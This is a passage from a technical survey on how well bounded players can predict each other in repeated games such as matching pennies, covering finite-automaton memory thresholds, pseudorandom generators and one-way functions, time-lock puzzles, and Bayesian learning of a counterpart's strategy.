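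Let the evader's automaton have *k* states and the predictor's *m*, with *m* larger than *k*. The game goes on forever, and each player wants the highest long-run average payoff. This average exists because play must enter a cycle. The current states of the two automata determine both moves in the round, and therefore both states in the next round. There are only *km* pairs of states, so some pair recurs within *km* + 1 rounds, and from then on play repeats. With 100 and 10,000 states, the cycle is at most a million rounds long. Only the cycle affects the average, so errors the predictor makes before it begins don't lower its average payoff.

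The predictor therefore succeeds if its average payoff reaches the clairvoyant value, which is 1 penny per round in matching pennies. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that a moderate advantage in memory is not enough. If *m* is *k*², *k*³ or any other fixed power of *k*, then as both automata grow, the value of the game between them approaches the value of a single round, which is 0 in matching pennies.

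### A random sequence hidden in the states

The evader does this by tossing a coin *k* times before play and storing one result in each state of its automaton. The automaton then cycles through the states in order, showing the side stored in each and ignoring the predictor. Anyone who remembered the first cycle could win every later round, but the predictor's only memory is its current state. In a 1991 working paper with the same title, Ben-Porath proves that this memory is too small.

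1. Fix the state in which the predictor begins a lap. Its guesses then depend only on the moves it sees during that lap, which carry no information about the next toss. The chance that it beats 50% by a given margin over the whole lap shrinks exponentially as *k* grows.
2. The predictor can begin a lap in only *m* different states, so the chance that it beats 50% by that margin from any of them is at most *m* times as large.
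3. If log *m* grows more slowly than *k*, this chance still goes to 0. Nearly every sequence that the evader might draw therefore defeats the predictor from all its states, and so in every lap.

A predictor with 10,000 states can carry at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, from one lap to the next. Against a 100-state evader, that is 0.133 bits per toss. To guess a fair coin correctly with probability *p*, a predictor needs at least 1 − *H*(*p*) bits per toss, where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. Setting this equal to 0.133 shows that the predictor can guess correctly at most about 71% of the time. The table shows the same limit for larger players with *m* = *k*².

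| Evader's states | Predictor's states | Most rounds the predictor can win | Its highest average, in pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 71% | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 53% | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 50.4% | 0.007 |

These are upper limits, and the predictor probably does worse, since it also needs states to keep track of its place in the lap. But they show how slowly the theorem's guarantee strengthens as the number of states grows, and an evader with 100 states is guaranteed little. In Neyman's version for fixed sizes, the evader can secure a payoff within ε of the value, in a game of any length, if *m* is at most *e*^(ε²*k*) and ε is small enough. If the evader has 100 states and the predictor has 10,000, ε would have to be about 0.30, and the theorem does not establish that 0.30 is small enough.

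A predictor with unlimited memory can work out an evader's 100-bit seed after at most 100 errors. If the predictor doesn't have enough memory to store 100 bits, the same seed can protect the evader forever, although imperfectly.

An evader larger than the predictor may not need random bits. Neyman proves that if *k* is much larger than *m* log *m*, a single fixed sequence holds every *m*-state predictor close to the value of the game. There are few enough *m*-state automata that a random sequence is likely to defeat them all, so such a sequence must exist. The evader could publish the sequence, because even a designer who knew it could not build an *m*-state automaton to exploit it.

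### The exponential threshold

A large enough predictor can win nearly every round. Ben-Porath's predictor switches to another candidate after an error, like the stored-list predictor in iterated matching pennies. It needs a separate section of states for each automaton the evader might be using. A 100-state automaton for matching pennies has about 10⁴³⁰ possible tables, and Ben-Porath's bound allows the predictor 100 states for each.

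Neyman found a much smaller predictor, which does not have to identify the evader. Its states form a long series of blocks. Each block contains a random guess for each of the evader's next *k* moves and a random return point, all chosen before play begins.

1. In each round, the predictor plays the best reply to the current guess.
2. If the guess is wrong, it goes to the start of the next block.
3. If all *k* guesses in a block are right, it goes back to the return point and repeats the block from there.

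As long as the guesses are right, the predictor's reply depends only on the evader's move, which depends only on the evader's state, so the evader's next state depends only on its present one. The evader has *k* states, so after *k* rounds it must be in a state it has already been in during that block. If the return point is the round in which the evader was last in that state, both automata are back where they were in that round, and the predictor wins every round from then on. In matching pennies, a block works with probability at least 1/(*k*2ᵏ), so a predictor with several times *k*2ᵏ blocks will almost certainly reach one that works.

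Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, improved the construction by tolerating a few errors. Each of their blocks has random moves for slightly more than *k* rounds, with two marks placed at random. The predictor plays these moves and counts how many rounds it wins between the marks. If it wins nearly all of them, it returns to the first mark and repeats that stretch for as long as it keeps winning nearly every round. Otherwise it tries the next block.

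The loop closes if the evader is in the same state at both marks. If the errors in a block are few and far apart, at least *k* of its rounds are well away from any error. With slightly more than *k* such rounds, the evader must be in the same state in two of them, and only a small share of the rounds between those two can be errors. Many more random sequences pass this test than would pass if no errors were allowed, so the predictor needs fewer blocks. With 1.999ᵏ states, its average payoff in matching pennies is already just below 1 penny.

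This construction gives half of an exact threshold. Let *I* be the set of moves available to the evader in each round and *J* the set available to the predictor. Neyman and Spencer prove that the predictor's payoff approaches the clairvoyant value in every zero-sum game with these moves exactly when, in the limit,

log *m* / *k* ≥ min(log |*I*|, log |*J*|),

where |*I*| and |*J*| are the numbers of moves. The smaller number matters because the predictor only has to find its own best reply. If the evader has ten moves but the predictor has two, the predictor needs about 2ᵏ states, not 10ᵏ. If the predictor has ten moves and the evader two, at most two of the ten are needed as replies. A particular game may have a lower threshold, for example if one reply is best against several of the evader's moves.

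Below the threshold, the predictor cannot carry enough bits from lap to lap to keep winning. In matching pennies, the threshold for a *k*-state evader is *m* ≈ 2ᵏ predictor states. For a 100-state evader, this is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, far more than 10,000, which is about 2^13.3. The theorem describes the limit as *k* grows, so it does not give an exact threshold for *k* = 100. A factor such as *k*² makes no difference in the limit, but it would multiply the predictor's size by 10,000 when *k* = 100.

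In these results, the predictor also chooses its automaton at random. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, considered a single fixed automaton that must win all but finitely many rounds against every *n*-state opponent. An automaton with 2ⁿ states times a polynomial in *n* can do this, but none with noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ states can. Makarov withdrew the paper seven weeks after posting it because a reviewer had pointed out that others had already proved its main results in a more general form. The stated reason does not cast doubt on the bound.

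### What happens when both players double

Suppose an evader has 100 states and a predictor has 2¹⁰⁰, roughly the threshold. If both players double in size, the evader has 200 states and the threshold rises to 2²⁰⁰, the square of what it was, but the predictor has only 2¹⁰¹ states. The ratio log₂ *m* / *k* falls from 1 to about 0.5, and by the same count of bits as before, the predictor can win at most 89% of rounds. After ten doublings, the evader has 102,400 states and the predictor has 2¹¹⁰, and the predictor can win at most 52% of rounds.

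If the predictor and the evader grow by the same proportion, the predictor therefore moves further from clairvoyance, even if it starts with vastly more states. To stay at the threshold, it would have to double its number of states every time the evader added one.

### Partial advantage and the time it takes

A predictor with 2^(θ*k*) states, where θ is between 0 and 1, falls between having a negligible advantage and predicting fully. Counting bits gives an upper limit on its success, but when Neyman and Spencer listed the question as open, nobody had shown how close a predictor could come to that limit. Neyman had conjectured that the value of the game settles at a level that depends only on θ and changes smoothly with it, except perhaps for a jump at one point. Neyman and Spencer ruled out a jump at the threshold for full prediction, because a predictor just below it already does nearly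 as well as a clairvoyant one.

A predictor at the threshold may also take a long time to succeed. If each of Neyman's blocks has one chance in 10³² of working against a 100-state evader, the predictor may have to try about 10³² blocks. At a billion blocks per second, this would take more than three million billion years. The long-run average does not reflect this delay, because it depends only on the cycle that play eventually enters.

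A predictor with more memory can finish much sooner. Neyman and Spencer report a result from Neyman and Okada's *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (2000): a predictor with unlimited memory achieves the clairvoyant value if the number of rounds is large compared with *k* log *k*. A *k*-state automaton has roughly *k*ᵏ different strategies in matching pennies, so identifying one takes about *k* log₂ *k* bits. If the predictor guesses with the majority of the strategies that still fit the record, as it would against a short random seed, it makes fewer than a thousand errors against a 100-state evader and so wins at least 99% of 100,000 rounds. It may have to remember the whole record, which requires far more than 2¹⁰⁰ states. Neyman conjectured that even unlimited memory gives no advantage in games much shorter than *k* log *k* rounds, but Neyman and Spencer listed this as unproved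 in 2008.

### Players who remember only recent rounds

Game theorists also limit memory by letting a player's move depend only on the last *n* rounds, which they call bounded recall. Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that the predictor again needs exponentially more memory. If its recall *m* grows so slowly that (log *m*)/*n* goes to 0, its advantage over an evader with recall *n* vanishes in the limit.

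An evader with short recall can follow a long sequence. As long as no block of *n* moves occurs twice, the evader can work out its place in the sequence and its next move from the last *n* moves. With two possible moves there are 2ⁿ blocks of length *n*, so a recall of 20 rounds is enough to follow a cycle of up to 1,048,576 moves. The evader draws a random sequence much longer than the predictor's recall of *m* rounds. The predictor remembers two moves per round, its own and the evader's, so it holds at most 2*m* bits, too few to store the sequence. A player with bounded recall can also hold out against an unrestricted opponent for more rounds than an automaton with hidden states can. Neyman shows that an unrestricted opponent has no advantage over a player with recall *n*, in the limit, until the number of rounds exceeds some exponential function of *n*.

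Recall has a clear weakness as a measure of complexity. Ben-Porath describes a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who punishes forever if the other player defects in the first round, but forgives any later defection once the other player cooperates again. An automaton with three states can play this strategy, but no finite recall is enough, because the player must remember the first round however long the game lasts.

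### Two players against a stronger one

With three players, even a moderate advantage in memory can matter. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a version of matching pennies in which two players try to catch a third. One of the pair chooses top or bottom, and the other chooses left or right. The third player chooses west or east, and loses 1 if west meets top-left or east meets bottom-right. If the pair toss separate fair coins, the third player loses 1/4 on average. If they could use a shared coin to choose between top-left and bottom-right, the average loss would be 1/2.

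The two weaker players choose their strategies separately, but their moves can become correlated through the history they both remember. Bavly and Peretz show that the correlation they can use against the stronger player is at most proportional to *k*/*m*, where *k* is their recall and *m* is the stronger player's. If *m* grows faster than any fixed multiple of *k*, then in the limit the stronger player loses no more than it would against opponents who randomize independently. It still cannot predict either opponent's moves unless *m* is exponential in *k*.

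Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, let two players choose their automata together in secret. An automaton with *m* states that receives no input repeats itself within *m* rounds. Two such automata that respond to each other can look random to an outside observer for a number of rounds proportional to *m* log *m*. They cannot stay unpredictable for *m*² rounds, the number of pairs of states, because choosing the automata takes only about *m* log *m* random bits, and their moves eventually reveal all of this randomness to an observer who sees every move.

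This raises the threshold for predicting the pair. A third player whose automaton has *n* states gains no advantage as long as log *n* is small compared with *m* log *m*, but can predict the pair once log *n* exceeds a certain multiple of *m* log *m*. Like Neyman's predictor, Gossner and colleagues' tries random sequences of replies until one keeps winning. If *n* is much smaller than *m*, the pair can beat the third player with one fixed pair of automata, with no need to choose at random.

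### Memory limits when players can both gain

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players with unlimited memory who know the number of rounds defect in every round in every equilibrium. Limits on memory can change this. Neyman showed in 1985 that if the players are automata, an equilibrium close to full cooperation exists when the number of rounds *T* is large and each player's number of states lies between a fixed root of *T* and a fixed power of *T*. This range includes automata with more than *T* states, even though they can count the rounds and defect in the last one. If both players' numbers of states grow exponentially with *T*, the limits no longer matter and cooperation disappears.

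The players may also have to pay for memory. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) subtracts an amount *c* from a player's average payoff for each state. Full prediction then soon becomes too expensive. If each state costs a millionth of a penny per round, a 20-state evader pays 0.00002 pennies per round, while a predictor with 2²⁰ states pays about 1.05, more than the penny it would win each round.

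Under Hernández and Solan's theorem, as *c* goes to 0, players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in equilibrium if each gets more than the other could hold it to with a fixed move. In their equilibrium, the players first demonstrate that they can punish each other, then go through a long, prearranged exchange of moves, and finally repeat the moves that bring the agreed payoffs. To save states, each player has its automaton reuse some from the long exchange in the final phase. The player chooses them at random, because a counterpart that knew which ones were reused could use a smaller automaton.

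In 1988, Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein found a smaller set of possible payoffs. Their players chose automata without randomizing and cared about size only when two automata earned the same payoff. Hernández and Solan's larger set is empty for matching pennies. A player can win 1 penny per round against any fixed move, so both players would have to average more than 1, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. They leave open whether a zero-sum game has a single equilibrium payoff when players are penalized for using memory.

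### Is the number of states a good measure of capability?

The number of states measures what a player can remember during the game, not how hard its strategy is to find. Ben-Porath draws this distinction and suggests that the players may be people with unlimited abilities who use limited machines. In that case, the theorems compare the machines. A player who also had trouble designing a good machine might do much worse than the theorems imply.

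The model also treats every change of state as a single step, however much computation it would take in practice. Against a 100-state evader, the predictor that follows the majority of all possible strategies would have to keep track of more than 10²⁰⁰ strategies, and the model leaves out that work. The limits on simulation time therefore apply in addition to the limits on memory.

Ben-Porath shows that the result also holds for other measures of complexity, as long as the conversion between them and the number of states does not grow too fast. Bits do not meet this condition, because *b* bits provide 2ᵇ states, but the same conclusion follows. Against an evader with *b* bits, a predictor needs about 2ᵇ bits to reach the threshold, and *b*² bits are far too few.

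The threshold of 2¹⁰⁰ states is small when measured in bits, however, because a machine with that many states needs only 100 bits of working memory. A predictor with about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, can predict an evader with a billion states, and any phone has that much memory. If the evader merely repeats a hidden sequence, the predictor can record one full cycle and then play it back.

The comparison of working memories also leaves out the evader's table of moves. An evader with a billion states needs only 30 bits to track its current state, but it needs another billion bits to store a random move for each state. The predictor's memory is about as large as this table, so the exponential gap disappears for an evader that plays a stored random sequence if the table is counted. An evader without room for the table would have to compute its moves from a shorter seed, and a model that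 ignores the computation needed to change state cannot measure how hard that computation is to reverse.

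## Cryptographic hardness and unpredictability from short seeds

An evader without enough memory to store a billion random moves can compute them from a short random seed. A predictor with unlimited computing power would soon defeat a 256-bit seed by predicting, at each step, the move produced by most of the seeds that fit the evader's past moves. No real predictor can run the evader's program on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds (about 10⁷⁷), but it might find a shortcut. Cryptographers have worked out what must be true for no shortcut to exist.

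### From one-way functions to unpredictable moves

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a feasible time. Formally, a function *f* is one-way if some polynomial-time program computes it, but every polynomial-time program given *f*(*x*) for a random *x* has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. A chance is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other fixed power of 1/*n* as the input length *n* grows.

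A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient observer can tell from a truly random one. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali defined such generators by the next-bit test, which a generator passes if no efficient program that has seen the output so far can guess the next bit with a probability noticeably above 1/2. Guessing the next bit is also the predictor's task in matching pennies. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed that any generator passing this test also passes every other efficient test of randomness.

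To see why, suppose that a test outputs "generated" one percentage point more often on *n* generated bits than on *n* coin tosses. Consider sequences that begin with *i* generated bits and continue with coin tosses. As *i* rises from 0 to *n*, the frequency of "generated" rises by one point, so at least one of the *n* steps must raise it by 1/*n* of a point or more. To predict the bit added at that step, a predictor takes the generated bits before it, tosses a coin for the bit itself, fills in the rest with further tosses and runs the test. If the test outputs "generated", the predictor guesses the result of its first toss, and otherwise the opposite. For 1,000 bits, this guess is right at least 50.001% of the time, a small but non-negligible edge.

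One can build a generator from a one-way permutation *f*, a one-way function that maps the strings of a given length one-to-one onto themselves. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that if one picks some positions in *x* at random, no efficient program given *f*(*x*) and the positions can reliably guess whether the sum of the bits at those positions is odd or even. The evader keeps a secret string *x*, which starts as the seed, and repeats two steps.

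1. It shows heads if the bits of *x* in the chosen positions have an odd sum, and tails if the sum is even.
2. It replaces *x* with *f*(*x*).

The proof that this works goes through the moves in reverse order. Someone who knows *f*(*x*) can compute every later move but cannot guess the move that came from *x*, so no efficient program can predict the sequence from end to start. By Yao's theorem, this means no efficient program can distinguish the sequence from coin tosses, so none can predict it forward either.

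Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed that any one-way function is enough to build a pseudorandom generator, though by a more complicated method. The converse is easier, because a generator is itself a one-way function from seeds to sequences. Pseudorandom generators therefore exist if and only if one-way functions do.

In practice, programs use faster generators whose security nobody has derived from a simpler assumption. The standard version of ChaCha20, a cipher that protects much web traffic, can stretch a 256-bit key into about 2.2 trillion bits before its counter runs out. An evader could use each bit to play one round of matching pennies. A game with unequal odds, such as the train chase, needs several bits per move.

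A predictor that tests a trillion seeds per second would need about 38,000 years to test 2⁸⁰ of them, which is only about one in 10⁵³ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds. Unless there is a faster method than testing seeds one by one, the predictor will still win about half the rounds after all that work. If it becomes a million times faster, the evader can cancel the improvement by adding 20 bits to the seed.

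### When the answer is public but out of reach

Cryptographic hardness can change who wins a game. In an example from *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010), the first player picks a string *x* and sends *f*(*x*), where *f* is a one-way permutation. The second player replies with a string *z*, and wins 1 if *z* equals *x* but loses 1 otherwise.

In classical game theory, the second player always wins, because *f*(*x*) determines *x* and an unlimited player can try every string. If both players are efficient, the first player almost always wins, because the second has enough information to identify *x* but not enough time to find it. Picking strings at random is then an equilibrium, in the sense that neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another efficient strategy. With 256-bit strings, a second player who could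 test 2⁸⁰ of them would have about one chance in 10⁵³ of winning.

For any particular *f*(*x*), a very short program wins the game by printing *x*. Nobody can find this program in time, but its existence complicates definitions of rational play. Random guessing cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because after each message some efficient program does better.

Weaker requirements can allow equilibria that depend on threats a player would not carry out. Suppose that each player gains 2 if both send a string of zeros and loses 2 if only one does, while the other payoffs stay the same. Random play among the remaining strings can still count as an equilibrium, although the first player could send zeros and expect the second to do the same. Gradwohl and colleagues propose a definition that excludes equilibria based on such threats.

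Blum's method for tossing a coin over the telephone amounts to matching pennies without simultaneous moves. The evader first sends a commitment, an encoding that hides its move from an efficient predictor but that the evader can later open in only one way. The predictor then announces its guess, and the evader opens the commitment. The predictor does no better than chance, even though the move was fixed and the predictor held an encoding of it before guessing.

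Halpern and Pass give a one-player example of the same gap between unlimited and practical reasoning. A player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime, gaining $2 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or take $1. If computation took no time or effort, the player should always work out the answer. Because it does, most people would take the dollar once the number is large enough. Primality is an awkward example, since computers can quickly test numbers with hundreds of digits. Asking for a factor would illustrate the gap with much smaller numbers.

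### What an opponent could do without one-way functions

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Hubáček and colleagues' Theorem 4 concerns repeated two-player zero-sum games in which no single move is at least as good as every other move whatever the opponent does. If one-way functions did not exist and one player's number of random bits grew more slowly than the number of rounds *n*, an efficient opponent could average more than the value of the game by at least some fixed power of 1/*n*. No equilibrium between efficient players could then use so few random bits.

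The opponent in the proof treats the player's seed as a secret to learn. It uses an algorithm from Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate*, in which Alice and Bob share a secret and Eve watches their messages. Bob's next message may depend on the secret, the earlier messages and fresh coin tosses. Eve knows Bob's program and wants to predict the probabilities of his next message about as well as Alice, who knows both the program and the initial secret.

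1. She considers the secrets that fit the record so far, weighted by how likely each is.
2. If nearly all of them give nearly the same probabilities for Bob's next message, she predicts those probabilities and stops.
3. Otherwise she waits for the message and updates the weights.

When Eve has to wait, the likely secrets give different predictions for the next message, so seeing that message reduces the secret's entropy by at least a certain amount on average. A 256-bit secret has at most 256 bits of entropy, so Eve cannot expect to wait for long. The method extends the majority rule to counterparts who also toss fresh coins.

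An unlimited Eve can list every secret, but an efficient one needs another way to carry out the first step. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates the theorem that, if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient program can take another program's output and find random bits that would have produced it, with nearly the same probabilities as the bits actually used. Eve could then draw secrets that fit the record and run Bob's program forward on each. Naor and Rothblum prove that an efficient Eve can learn to imitate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

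Theorem 4 guarantees the opponent only a small gain. The opponent plays its minimax mixture until Eve's algorithm produces a prediction, exploits that prediction for one round, and then returns to the mixture. In matching pennies, the proof therefore guarantees a gain of at most one penny in the entire game, or a millionth of a penny per round over a million rounds. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient opponent could gain a fixed amount per round, as a computationally unlimited one can.

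### Predicting any efficient source

A later learning algorithm comes close to answering that question. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, show that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient learner can predict Bob in most rounds of a long enough interaction without knowing his program. They report that the number of rounds required falls from about *s*/(ε⁴δ²) to about *s*/(ε²δ), where *s* is the length of the secret in bits, ε is the allowed error in the predicted probabilities and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For a 256-bit secret with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is a drop from 256 million rounds to 256,000, ignoring constant factors.

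If the evader's moves do not depend on the predictor's, the predictor could run this learner in every round and win most of them, which seems to give the fixed gain that Hubáček and colleagues asked for. The argument does not directly cover an evader who reacts to the predictor's moves, because the record of play then depends on the predictor's own computation, which takes longer than the computations the learner can handle.

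The learner considers all programs at once, so it does not need to know Bob's. This idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. A sequence's universal probability is the chance that a universal Turing machine, fed random bits and run for *T* steps, produces output that begins with that sequence. Short programs contribute most because random bits are more likely to produce them. To predict the next move, the learner compares the universal probability of the record followed by heads with that of the record followed by tails.

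This works because the mixture gives any sequence at least about 2⁻ᵈ times the probability that the evader's program gives it, where *d* is the number of bits needed to describe the program and its seed. The predictor's total disadvantage compared with someone who knows the program and seed is therefore at most about *d* bits. Over *m* rounds, this averages at most about *d*/*m* bits per round, which approaches 0 as the game gets longer.

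Without a time limit, no program can compute these probabilities. Impagliazzo and Levin stated in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly at Random* (1990) that, with a time limit, an efficient program can estimate the probabilities for typical outputs of every efficient source exactly when one-way functions do not exist. They concluded that universal extrapolation is possible "precisely when cryptography is not." They left the detailed proofs for a final version. 33 years later, Hirahara and Nanashima supplied what they call the first written proof of the main proposition.

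Finding a short explanation for a record is closely related to predicting what comes next. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) studies the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a polynomial time limit. Its main theorem is that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm fails to find this length for a noticeable share of random strings.

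The learners described so far work for typical secrets. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) shows that every efficient source can be predicted under a stronger assumption, that an efficient algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest program for every string. The paper also constructs a family of next-bit predictors without any unproven assumption. If some efficient program can predict a source to within a fixed error, a predictor in this family can too, though it may be too slow for practical use.

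### Does opacity stand or fall with one-way functions?

If one-way functions exist, a player with a short seed can stay unpredictable to every efficient opponent, even in a long game. If they do not exist, an efficient opponent in a long game can eventually predict any efficient player who relies on such a seed.

The claim is too strong as a general rule. A player who tosses a fresh coin in every round is safe whether or not one-way functions exist, and so is one who plays only 100 rounds and uses a new bit of a 256-bit seed in each. Even if one-way functions exist, they do not protect players who do not use them.

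Even without one-way functions, equals could be unable to predict each other. Predicting a counterpart that runs for *t* steps counts as efficient even if it takes *t*² steps. For a counterpart that runs for 10¹⁵ steps, the prediction would then take 10³⁰ steps, which is 10¹⁵ times as many as an equal can run. Impagliazzo and Levin suggest in a footnote that any given level of technology allows either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both. This holds only if one ignores polynomial differences in speed, which can determine whether one equal can predict another.

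*Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that if "one-way puzzles" exist, even a quantum computer cannot feasibly predict every source that outputs quantum states. A quantum computer can generate such a puzzle together with its solution, but cannot efficiently find the solution from the puzzle alone. One-way puzzles may exist even if one-way functions do not, so quantum players might still be unable to predict each other even if ordinary cryptography fails.

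### Opaque to a rival, transparent to a partner

Anyone who has the seed of a pseudorandom sequence can predict the whole sequence. Two players who share a seed can therefore predict each other's every move, while their moves look random to a third player. This helps when the two are working together against the third, as in three-player matching pennies.

Two players can agree on a secret seed even if the third hears everything they say. In *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, Gossner (1998) assumed that players are computationally efficient and can talk only in public. He also assumed that a trapdoor function exists, which is a one-way function that becomes easy to invert with a secret key. He proved that the worst punishment the others can inflict on a player in equilibrium is then the same as if they shared randomness instead of tossing coins separately.

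In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) describe players who communicate only through their moves in the game. The players repeat an agreed sequence of moves until one of them deviates. The others then use their moves to send each other a seed under public-key encryption, and punish the deviator with a joint pseudorandom strategy. This method lets an efficient algorithm find an approximate equilibrium in repeated games with a fixed number of players, a problem that earlier work had suggested was intractable for three or more. To make the punishments credible, Halpern and colleagues limit how long the players punish and how long they use each key, because for every public key some program already contains the matching secret key.

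### Automata that nobody can learn by watching

In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to show that even finite automata can be hard to learn. The learner sees random strings, each labeled with whether a hidden automaton accepts it, and must predict the labels of new strings. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, then every efficient learner will do no noticeably better than guessing on some automata of moderate size.

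In the proof, each string contains an encrypted message, its label is one bit of that message, and the automaton has the decryption key built into its states. Anyone can produce such examples by encrypting messages with the public key, so seeing them does not help break the encryption. A learner that could predict the labels of new strings would break the encryption.

Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can efficiently identify any automaton if it may test strings of its choice and receives a counterexample whenever its hypothesis is wrong. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire extended this to automata that the learner cannot reset. A predictor in a repeated game can learn this way because it chooses its own moves and each wrong guess is a counterexample. A player that uses a small deterministic automaton is therefore poorly protected against a predictor with ample memory. A generator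 with a 256-bit state is also an automaton, but it has up to 2²⁵⁶ states, so a method whose running time grows with the number of states is useless against it.

### Computations that more processors cannot shorten

A predictor with a million processors can test a million seeds at once, but some computations seem to gain almost nothing from extra processors. In 1996, Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a time-lock puzzle based on such a computation. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number *N*, and repeats this *t* times. Each squaring needs the previous result. *N* is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can reach the answer in a few thousand steps. As far as anyone knows, everyone else must do all *t* squarings in order.

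Such a computation could protect an evader that has no secrets. Suppose the evader's next move depends on the result of a long chain of squarings that starts from the record of the previous round, and the evader finishes the chain just before it has to move. A predictor that knows the evader's whole program can start the same chain at the same moment, but it cannot finish earlier if its processors are no faster, however many it has. A predictor with a single processor twice as fast would finish in half the time.

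Rivest published a puzzle called LCS35 in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science. It required about 80 trillion successive squarings, and he expected it to last 35 years, allowing for improvements in computers. Bernard Fabrot solved it in April 2019, about 15 years early, after running an ordinary desktop processor for three and a half years. By then, a group led by Simon Peffers was close to solving it with a specially programmed chip that needed only about two months, making it about 20 times as fast as the desktop. Neither found a way to avoid the squarings, but Rivest had underestimated how fast they could be done in sequence.

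A verifiable delay function adds a quick way for others to check the result. Dan Boneh and colleagues defined such functions in 2018, and blockchain designers adopted them to generate public random numbers that nobody can compute early. Several candidates, including MinRoot, compute a root in a finite field through a long chain of multiplications. In 2024, Alex Biryukov and colleagues showed that parallel processors can shorten this chain. An attacker computes the roots of small primes in advance, searches for a way to write the number as a product of those primes, and multiplies their roots together. The attack needs a lot of hardware, but it contradicts the assumption that extra processors would not help.

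### How the defense can fail

All these defenses except fresh coins rest on unproven assumptions. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, where P is the class of problems that efficient programs can solve and NP is the class whose solutions they can check. The converse may not hold. Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that it is a long-standing open question whether one-way functions must exist if some NP problems are hard on average. Impagliazzo called a world with such problems but no one-way functions Pessiland. Its inhabitants would face many hard problems but could not use them to stay unpredictable from a short seed.

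Even if one-way functions exist, a particular generator may have a weakness, and machine learning can help find it. In 2019, Aron Gohr trained neural networks to distinguish the output of a weakened version of the small cipher Speck from random data. He used them to recover keys after 11 of the cipher's 22 rounds of scrambling, with less computation than earlier attacks. The attack did not break the full cipher.

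An evader can also lose its protection without any advance in mathematics. Anyone who obtains the current state of its generator can compute every later move, though a generator that replaces *x* with *f*(*x*) still hides the earlier ones. A seed may also have fewer possible values than its length suggests. In 2008, the developers of the Debian operating system disclosed that a programming error had left a widely used generator with little more than a process number as its seed for almost two years. A predictor could test all of the about 32,768 possible seeds in moments.

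A large quantum computer would break the schemes that depend on factoring, including time-lock puzzles, because Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors numbers efficiently. Lov Grover's search algorithm, the best general quantum attack on a seed, is much less damaging because it would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit seed. Doubling the length of the seed would restore the original level of security. But a predictor whose computing power grows exponentially with the length of the evader's seed can search all the seeds, so the evader again needs a fresh coin flip for every round.

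## Learning to predict a counterpart from its past moves

A predictor needs its counterpart's program to simulate the counterpart or search through its possible seeds, but often it has only a record of past moves. Learning from this record is useful for equals because they cannot both simulate each other in full, and learning does not require either to complete the other's reasoning before the other acts. But the counterpart also learns from the predictor's moves and chooses its next move accordingly, so each player's learning changes the behavior the other is trying to learn.

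### Beliefs with a grain of truth

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two players can learn to predict each other if they repeat the same game forever and see all of each other's moves. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the counterpart might be using, updates them by Bayes's rule after every round, and plays a best reply to its current beliefs. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs. Their forecasts become accurate with probability 1, provided that each player's initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other really uses.

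Even a small grain limits how often the player can predict badly. Suppose the counterpart's strategy is deterministic and the player initially gives it a probability of 1/1,000. That strategy correctly predicts every move, so the probability the player assigns to the whole record can never fall below 1/1,000. Each round in which the player gives the actual move a probability of 1/2 or less cuts this figure at least in half, so there can be at most nine such rounds, however long the game lasts. This holds even if the counterpart is itself learning, because a strategy specifies a response to every possible record.

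Both players choose best replies to nearly accurate forecasts, so their play approaches an approximate equilibrium. The forecasts become accurate only for the path that play actually takes, so a player who never defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may stay wrong forever about how the other would respond to a defection.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which the condition holds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round *t*, or until either player defects, and then defect forever. Neither knows the other's *t*, which may be infinite. The best reply to any such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind. For example, a player who thinks the other will very probably defect first in round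 20 does best to start defecting in round 19, which is also a strategy the other player considers possible.

### When the best reply falls outside the beliefs

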